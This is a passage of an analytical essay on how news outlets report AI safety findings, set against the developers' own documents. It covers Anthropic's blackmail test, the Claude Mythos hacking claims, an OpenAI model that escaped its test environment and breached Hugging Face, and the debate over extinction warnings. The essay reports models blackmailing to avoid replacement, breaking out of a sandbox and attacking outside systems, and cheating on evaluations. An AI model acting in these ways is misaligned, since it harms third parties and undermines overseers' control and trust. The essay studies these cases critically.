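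Researchers could measure this with existing methods. They could list the safety claims in a year's system cards, find the articles that repeated them, and record whether each article attributed the claim to the company and quoted someone independent. Six months later, they could check which claims had failed and which outlets had reported the failures. Like journalists, researchers often wouldn't know whether claims about a company's internal conduct were true, but they could still record whether each article made clear that it was taking the company's word.

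## What happens to a technical finding on its way into the news?

To learn how much of a finding reaches the reader, we have to take one finding at a time and compare the developer's own document with its announcement, the first reports, the headlines and any later correction. Studies of tone don't measure this. Three findings from 2025 and 2026 drew enough coverage for this comparison. All three were alarming, and outlets may handle routine findings differently.

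### A blackmail test at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

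Some details in the system card affect how worrying this is. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Given more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails implied that the new model shared its values. Earlier Claude models also chose blackmail, but less often. Anthropic described such extreme behaviour as rare and difficult to elicit.

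The 84% figure is consistent with blackmail being "rare", because it applies only to a situation built to produce blackmail. If one real task in a million resembled the test, the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than one in a million, though nobody knows the true share. The test is good evidence that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but almost no evidence of how often users would encounter it.

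Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), doesn't mention the blackmail test. It mostly covers coding scores, prices and new features, with one sentence near the end on safety testing and extra protections. Reporters must have found the blackmail story in the system card or in each other's work, so any exaggeration can't have come from the announcement.

The first reports were more careful than their headlines. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained that the model had only two choices and that such behaviour was rare. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*'s *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test "highly contrived". Perhaps the most misleading headline was *Entrepreneur*'s *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, but the article (Shibu, 2025) contained every detail in the table below. Axios' *Anthropic's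 new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) omitted the most details, though its reporters pressed Anthropic's executives, who insisted that the model was safe after some fixes.

| Does the article mention: | BBC | Nolan | Axios | Shibu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company or emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only two options | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How often | "often" | "in most" scenarios | "on multiple occasions" | 84% |
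| Rare outside such tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More often than earlier Claude models | Yes | No | No | Yes |

eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* and Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also told readers about the restricted choice. So five of these six articles answered the most important question about the test, whether Anthropic had left the model any other way out. But none of the six headlines even mentioned that there had been a test.

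Other outlets' headlines had the same problem. The Decoder wrote that Claude "blackmailed an engineer", but the engineer was fictional. PC Gamer's headline gave the 84% as a percentage of "rollouts", a word AI researchers use for test runs and most other people use for product launches. PC Gamer did warn in the article that the figure "requires context". Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model "isn't afraid to use" blackmail, though the line under the headline called the affair fabricated.

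Anyone who read one of the better articles to the end could have judged the test fairly well, but people who only scanned headlines would have come away thinking that an AI model blackmails anyone who tries to switch it off.

### How the blackmail story aged

When Anthropic published a follow-up study in June, Fortune (2025) again told readers that the experiment was "highly engineered". Later accounts of that research gave a higher rate, up to 96% for Opus 4 in one scenario.

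In May 2026 Anthropic reported a better result, saying that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on this evaluation and never resorted to blackmail. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, a footnote added that Sonnet 4.5's rate was slightly above zero (under 1%) and that later models might have seen descriptions of the test during training. The second qualification matters much more, because a model that recognises the test might behave well only there. Anthropic itself had separated a strong claim from its main qualification, and a reporter in a hurry would copy only the claim.

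Anthropic also tried to explain where the behaviour had come from. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company thought internet text portraying AI as evil was the primary cause. Silicon Canals presented science fiction as the proven cause and treated the 96% as a general rate. On 3 October 2026, more than 16 months after the system card appeared, it published a correction that distinguished the researchers' preferred hypothesis from what they had established and limited the 96% to the test that produced it. Explicit corrections like this are valuable, but readers of the original article would have had to return to the page to find it.

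Some people on social media attacked Anthropic for what the tests had revealed. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) feared that the backlash would make other developers less open. She mentioned that Google had recently published a model's documentation weeks late and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them, but her worry is reasonable. A company that expects headlines about its worst test result to leave out the conditions of the test has less reason to publish that result.

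### Two claims about Claude Mythos

Anthropic took a different route with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026, and led with the alarming finding. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) recalls the company's warning that Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

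Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had made two claims. It said Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and much better at exploiting them, which means working out how to use a known weakness to break in. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can improve greatly at one and only slightly at the other. Anthropic described the two improvements together as a "leap", and a word like "hacking" covers both.

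Some accounts also left out who had made the claims. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from a Washington think tank, stated as fact that the model had autonomously found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Accounts also differed roughly tenfold on the number of flaws. Insurance Journal reported "thousands" and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported "tens of thousands", though both attributed the figure to the launch.

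The British government's AI Security Institute provided a good outside comparison by testing the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field where models were already improving rapidly. It found significant gains on multi-step simulated attacks and continued improvement on shorter hacking puzzles. Those findings would fit in a two-sentence news item, and they are less frightening than the company's announcement but not reassuring.

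In the following weeks, officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and the White House considered rules on releasing new models. By mid-May, the coverage had become more sceptical. Axios reported that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results. Insurance Journal wrote on 20 May that the early fears "are looking overstated", and its headline shortened this to "Overstated". Wiblin responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to criticism that the press and his own organisation, 80,000 Hours, had exaggerated the model's importance. He put the chance that they had at "50/50".

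Epoch AI, a research group, published its review on 11 June, about nine weeks after the launch. To assess exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them testing that skill, into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

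It was harder to measure how good Mythos was at finding flaws, because no suitable benchmark was still difficult enough for the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise doesn't prove that Mythos was far better than older models, because organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of use of the model for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used software tool that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

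On this evidence, the April coverage and the May correction were both too sweeping. Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but its practical advance in finding them was unclear. Insurance Journal's verdict was also partly about a separate question, whether Mythos would dramatically increase hacking. A model that only selected organisations can use can be a large advance without causing a wave of attacks in its first month.

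Some of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview, a detail headlines tend to omit. Some people who thought it no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier, weaker version. Those comparisons were correct, but Anthropic's partners weren't using that version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* covered the AI Security Institute's tests of the stronger version and included the caveat that the faster progress could be a new trend or a one-off.

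News coverage had moved on by the time Epoch AI separated the two claims. Two weeks later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download had made the dispute moot.

### An OpenAI test that reached another company

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they had left the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

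OpenAI said in its statement that the findings were preliminary and that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, which was the main test condition. But nearly every outlet quoted the statement's most striking phrase, "unprecedented cyber incident".

Some of the first reports mentioned that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the safeguards for the test. These included Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Gold's *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (2026), a CNN report that also compared the incident to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory. Henrys' *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, written for the British radio station LBC, mentioned a security test but not the reduced safeguards. A reader of that article would reasonably conclude that the protections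 on OpenAI's public products had failed.

This time one headline did include the setting, which took only three extra words: *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Other headlines emphasized drama. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) added that the models had "launched their own hack". The Jerusalem Post's *Advanced OpenAI models break into internet, hack other company without direction* is accurate in that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but it omits that OpenAI had set them a hacking task.

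*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI, as Henrys' headline did. The phrase does not appear in anything Henrys quoted from the company. It suggests a model turning against its makers, whereas these models were pursuing their assigned task by a route that OpenAI had tried to block. That is a different failure, but still a serious one, and arguably more worrying because it could happen with any task.

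OpenAI had called the test environment "highly isolated", a flattering phrase that Gold's report strengthened to "sealed off". CNN corrected this the next day in a follow-up, carried by NBC Palm Springs as *OpenAI AI Model Escapes Test Environment and Accesses Company Systems* (2026). In it, Jessica Ji of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explained that the models had limited network access so that they could install what they needed.

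The bigger correction took five weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in a technical report that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the models on 27 June, and that on-call staff had looked into it and decided the test could continue. The models had also reached outside systems besides Hugging Face's. People who had read in July about software breaking free learned only if they were still following the story in August that staff had seen a warning and let the test continue, which is the more useful fact for judging the company. Neither Gold nor Henrys mentioned the warning in July, and they could hardly have known about it unless somebody at OpenAI told them.

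Only a specialist newsletter reported how unusual the behaviour was. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites AI Security Institute tests in which all five leading models tried to cheat on hacking evaluations, at rates of 8% to 14%, which the institute considers a lower bound. About half of the cheating runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, involved attacking a system other than the intended target. The breach of another company was new, but the underlying tendency to cheat was common, including among other developers' models.

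### Who exaggerates in health news

We can't tell from these three stories how often the distortion begins with the organisation that announces a finding, but researchers have measured this for health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by advising readers more directly to change their behaviour, claiming cause where the study had found only a correlation, or applying animal research to people.

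| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the exaggeration reporters introduced themselves. For claims about causes, about 75 of the 92 stories that followed an exaggerated press release were exaggerated, as were about 30 of the 169 that followed an accurate one. So roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. The same calculation gives about 76% for advice and 86% for animal research.

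Reporters may not have copied all of this exaggeration from press releases. A press officer and a journalist might each be tempted to overstate a study linking wine to cancer, and Sumner and colleagues could not rule this out because their study was observational. They also measured exaggeration against the journal articles, some of which were probably exaggerated too.

More surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that exaggeration helped a press release get into the news. For claims about causes, 57% of exaggerated releases received coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caution didn't seem to reduce coverage either. Releases with a caveat about cause received coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without, though few releases included one.

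Press offices may have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that overstated claims about causes became less common after the 2014 study appeared. This was not a trial, so something other than the criticism may have made press officers more careful. The improvement is still encouraging because it needed no new law and no change in how newspapers make money.

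The comparison with AI is imperfect because a university's press office summarises a paper that independent reviewers have usually read, while an AI developer often runs the test and writes both the system card and the announcement. If the announcement matches the system card, a reporter still does not know whether the company's claims are accurate.

### Which details disappear, and where

In the body of these articles, comparisons with other models were omitted more often than anything else. Nolan and Axios left them out of the blackmail story, and Gold's report on the OpenAI incident had none. Henrys included one only in the final lines, quoting an engineer who said his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models. The articles omitted frequency almost as often. Only one of the four in the blackmail table gave the 84% figure, and percentages that did spread tended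 to appear without the scenario they came from.

Test conditions usually appeared in the articles but not in the headlines. Writers dropped expressions of uncertainty one word at a time, as when "looking overstated" became "overstated". This can happen without anyone intending it, because each writer shortens the previous version and qualifiers are the easiest words to cut.

In health news, most of the exaggeration was already in the press release, but these AI stories only partly fit that pattern. Newsrooms introduced the worst wording about the blackmail test, although the document they worked from set out the conditions clearly. With Mythos, Anthropic combined two claims that needed separate evidence, and some outlets then dropped the attribution. In the OpenAI case, newsrooms added "went rogue", which an editor could easily fix, but the most important omission was the warning in June,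 which only the company could have supplied. When a developer has published a finding in full, newsrooms seem to do more of the damage, while developers seem to do more through their decisions about what to publish and when.

The missing comparisons matter most to people deciding which company to trust. Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, wrote at the time that blackmail appeared in all the leading models, not just Claude, and both the BBC and Shibu quoted him. A customer who read only the headlines and switched to a rival might well have ended up with a model with the same fault, from a company that hadn't disclosed it.

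## When a company warns about its own product, is that evidence?

People tend to believe a statement more when it harms the person making it, so a company seems more credible when it publishes alarming things about its own product. But many commentators think AI developers profit from sounding dangerous. That argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a little-known researcher left Anthropic.

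### Five days in September

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes much of what he wrote. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but believed they must build it first because nobody else would be careful. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

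Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* also reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, and that he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Shorter accounts tended to leave out these two statements.

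Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty. President Trump said his only concern was losing to China.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not to stop training them. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared, after the Hugging Face break-in, that a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet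 within 6 to 12 months. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access for evaluators, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

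### Why this warning spread when others didn't

Others had resigned with warnings before Coxon. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's audience with those of two earlier researchers, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives the latest figure for it.

| | Main complaint | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
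| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Developers are racing to superintelligence | 169 million in five days |

A view is one display of a post, so one person can generate many views. Lichtenberg first cited 100 million views, then mistakenly called them 100 million "accounts".

He also called Leike's message nearly identical to Coxon's. But Leike accused his employer of neglecting safety, while Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors and feared it would have to. Gizmodo noted that the peril Sharma described came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Of the three, Leike said the most about how a company behaved, but his post drew about one twenty-eighth as many views as Coxon's.

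Timing explains some of the difference. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that models had broken out of test environments. Hubinger's reply must have helped too, since companies usually play down what a departing employee says.

Chance may explain a good deal of the rest. An information cascade begins when people copy what others have visibly done and stop relying on their own judgement. Suppose readers see a claim one after another and share it if they think it is probably true. The claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each reader's own judgement is right 60% of the time. If the first two readers share the claim, a third who privately doubts it will reason that two judgements outweigh one and share it too, as will every later reader. The first two readers will both share a false claim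 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and a true one 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A million shares therefore make the claim 2.25 times as likely to be true as false, or 69% likely to be true, the same as the first two shares alone.

Real users also share posts because they are frightened or amused, which makes the count even less informative. Journalists copy each other too. In the interview with Straight Arrow, Charlie Warzel described a "swarming effect" in which reporters feel that the whole world is discussing something because their own feeds are full of it.

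People judge a danger to be more likely if they can easily recall hearing about it. In an availability cascade, each repetition of a claim therefore makes it seem more plausible, and people who find it plausible repeat it. Lichtenberg, who takes the idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's enormous audience is therefore no reason to believe him either more or less than Leike.

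Whether somebody organised the attention also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A publicity campaign would only explain why so many people saw the post. The Washington Post, quoted in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026), reported that people on the political right accused Coxon "with little evidence" of being a plant. He said he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement beforehand.

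### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Commentators who agree on little else make versions of this accusation. One version is that warnings advertise a model's power, since a model capable of ending humanity must also be capable of doing a company's routine work. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise capital. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign group, calls this "criti-hype". A second version is that the warnings distract people from present harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, favours a third version, regulatory capture, in which a company frightens lawmakers into writing rules that protect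 it from competitors.

The suspicion that such warnings are publicity goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible paragraphs. It released only a smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news and spam. The announcement drew attention, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking it. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That counts a little against the original fear, but the episode is little evidence of OpenAI's motive, because a cautious company and one that wanted headlines would both have held the program back.

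Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the fullest case that the companies' warnings are sincere. He argues that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For outside opinion, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The survey doesn't confirm Hubinger's number, because it covers a broader outcome and sets no ten-year limit, but it does show that company press offices didn't invent the worry. Academics may also gain from their field seeming important, but marketing can't easily explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak about the danger. If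 such warnings were marketing, we would expect them from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, but he says he isn't worried.

The evidence about Amodei's past is stronger still. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety. Someone who was only promoting a company would be very unlikely to have started years before it existed. But a long-held belief can become profitable, which gives its holder less reason to question it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* criticized Musk's warnings for keeping him in the press, but acknowledged that he might believe them anyway.

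Whether a plot to frighten people about AI would be bad business depends on its audience. Fear seems a poor way to sell software to customers. A Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times (2024) observed that people might be more patient with AI's early problems if they hadn't heard so often that it could kill them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. But investors may react differently, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

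Regulatory capture makes more commercial sense as a motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked in June for mandatory testing of advanced models. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for rules to spare smaller companies, which suggests he isn't trying to crush start-ups. Mandatory testing wouldn't protect Anthropic from Google or OpenAI either. But a slowdown that binds every company benefits whichever one is ahead, so that company would have reason to want one whether or not it was worried.

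The likelihood ratio helps sort these clues by comparing how likely each one is if a company is truly worried and if it cares only about promotion and protection from rivals. The percentages below are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| What the company does | If worried | If merely promotional | A 50% belief that it is worried becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that AI could be catastrophic | 90% | 60% | 60% |
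| Asks for a slowdown that binds everyone | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Has a senior safety researcher who publicly admits there is no plan | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Gives outside evaluators lasting access and lets them publish | 50% | 10% | 83% |

The warning that made most of the headlines is weak evidence, because a worried company and a promotional one would both give it. Hubinger's admission is much stronger evidence, because it gives customers no reason to buy and a promotional company would try hard to prevent it just before a share sale. If he wrote without permission, though, it is better evidence about him than about Anthropic. The promise about evaluators belongs in the last row only once they are inside the company and reporting. There was also evidence against real worry. Shortly before these warnings, Anthropic disclosed that it had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to testing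 bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. There may have been legal or diplomatic reasons for that, but a worried company would presumably want more testers.

Showing that a company is sincere doesn't show that it is right. People who fear superintelligence are more likely to join Anthropic, so we'd expect to find many worried people there even if the danger were small. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding this much worry if AI is a serious threat to human survival and a 60% chance if it isn't. A reader who had put the threat at 2% should then raise her estimate to about 3%, even if she is certain that everyone at Anthropic means what they say. Amodei's 2013 debate is excellent evidence that he is sincere, but it also shows that his fear began long before he could have seen anything inside a company. The reasons he gave in September are more useful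 evidence than his fear, because outsiders can examine the Hugging Face break-in.

### One who quit and one who stayed

Coxon's warning was costly because he gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions. If Coxon had only wanted attention, he could have waited until they began to vest in November. He kept his OpenAI shares, but they don't seem to have softened his criticism, since he was, if anything, harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

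We can be fairly confident, then, that Coxon meant it. He was also well placed to know whether his central claim was true, because it concerned what his colleagues believed and he had heard them talk in private. Hubinger confirmed it within hours, and so did Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that he had already left. Coxon's job gave him little advantage over other AI researchers in judging whether AI will kill everyone by 2030.

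There is also a selection effect. If a company has 3,000 employees and each has a one in a thousand chance of resigning in alarm in a given year, even though the danger is negligible, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will resign. A single resignation, however sincere, is therefore very weak evidence of danger. Thirty in a year would be much stronger evidence, since the company should expect about three. Lichtenberg mentions that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of pacing development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but that many signers are harder to dismiss as the few anxious people in any large workforce.

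A chief executive has more to gain from a warning, and can also act on the danger. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed someone else's permission to slow down. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone lets a less careful one take the lead. That may be true, but a company that was only promoting itself would say the same, so carrying on while asking everybody to stop is consistent with both sincerity and self-promotion. We could learn much only from an act that would hurt the company if its rivals didn't follow, such as delaying a profitable model.

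Asked on CNN whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish reposting of a Fox News column, he added that there was some chance of things going wrong but that it was not so high. A year earlier he had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These statements can be reconciled if the 25% includes disasters that most people survive, but a viewer who heard only one of them could not know that.

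### What reporters asked, and what they missed

Reporters repeated the 10% figure far more widely than any reason for it. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter, Geoff Bennett, asked good questions about what the number meant and whether the industry had something to gain. His only guest was Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon before the announcement. Ramkumar explained how a model that trains itself might learn to reject human commands, but not why anyone should put the chance of disaster at 10% instead of 1%. He also said that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", although Coxon still owned OpenAI shares.

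Axios explained the number better, noting that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A reporter with no technical knowledge could also have asked Hubinger what would make him halve the figure, or how his earlier forecasts had turned out.

Several accounts confused the two researchers' claims. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and gave no probability in the passages that outlets quoted. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined these into a more than 10% chance of extinction by the next World Cup, and Bennett attributed the 10% to Coxon. If we spread a 10% risk evenly over ten years, the chance by mid-2030 is about 4%. It would be lower if the danger rises as models improve, as Hubinger fears. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* got this right,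 and reported that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not the company's, and concerned future systems.

The Irish Times article was nevertheless one of the few to look for disagreement. It reported that 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and other experts had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. That is less than a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's figure, even though it covers a period more than seven times as long. The forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT, so some of the forecasters might answer differently now. The newspaper also interviewed Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, who thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth but that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". Readers of that article would at least know that the number was disputed. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate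 was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect.

Critics attacked the coverage from opposite sides. Prospect found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from, and the linguist Emily Bender complained there that reporters treat people in the industry as experts and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling people that software had become conscious and was about to kill them. But Coxon's published thread doesn't depend on machines being conscious, and a machine could be dangerous without consciousness. Jones wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both just described it happening in their own laboratories. A sceptic may discount those accounts as self-interested, but they are evidence. Alexander,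 on the other side, complained that cynical commentators start from the speakers' motive and don't look at what they said before they had one. Both sides have a point, but both focused more on who was speaking than on whether the argument was sound.

Forlini (2026), an AI reporter, made the most practical criticism in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She gave Coxon credit for surrendering his shares but wrote that he had named no project to shut down, no ignored warning and no law to pass. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that this wasn't whistleblowing, because Coxon had revealed nothing secret. That is accurate, but it would be unfair to hold it against him, since a person can be right about a danger without having caught anyone breaking a rule. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* showed how a newsroom could address the missing detail.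 It set Hubinger's warning beside Anthropic's published tests and three incidents, which the company had disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission.

Three months later Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complained that the people issuing warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down. Her latest example was technology companies calling for the urgent adoption of post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Unlike Coxon's warning, this one included a specific remedy, and outside experts could judge whether it was needed.

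## When have reporters exposed what a developer did not disclose?

Jacob Coxon told the public what his colleagues feared, but he revealed no secrets. Other insiders have given reporters contracts, emails and figures that their company had not disclosed. The six clearest cases all concern OpenAI, perhaps because it had more to hide than its rivals or because more of its staff were willing to talk. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also admitted that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation.

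### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Willison (2024) quotes the main passage. The agreement barred people for life from criticizing the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Vox also gave a comparison that AI stories often lack, reporting that such a clause was uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to the follow-up excerpted in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

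Sam Altman replied the next day in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he "did not know this was happening". His denial is weak evidence that he didn't know, since an executive who had known would have had the same reason to deny it.

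But Vox had obtained the documents, and on 22 May it published some of them, including one from April 2023 that Altman had signed, Business Insider reported. Gizmodo added that three other current or former executives had signed related papers, and that OpenAI had given some employees only a week to decide. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but readers could now check the published papers instead of relying on his account of them.

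The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. A commenter in *OpenAI fallout*, on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the company hadn't said "all", and that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so. The public would therefore hear the same silence whether OpenAI had released everyone or everyone except its most dangerous critics. For the same reason, former employees' silence in the years before the story was very weak evidence that OpenAI was well run.

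### A fifth of the computing power

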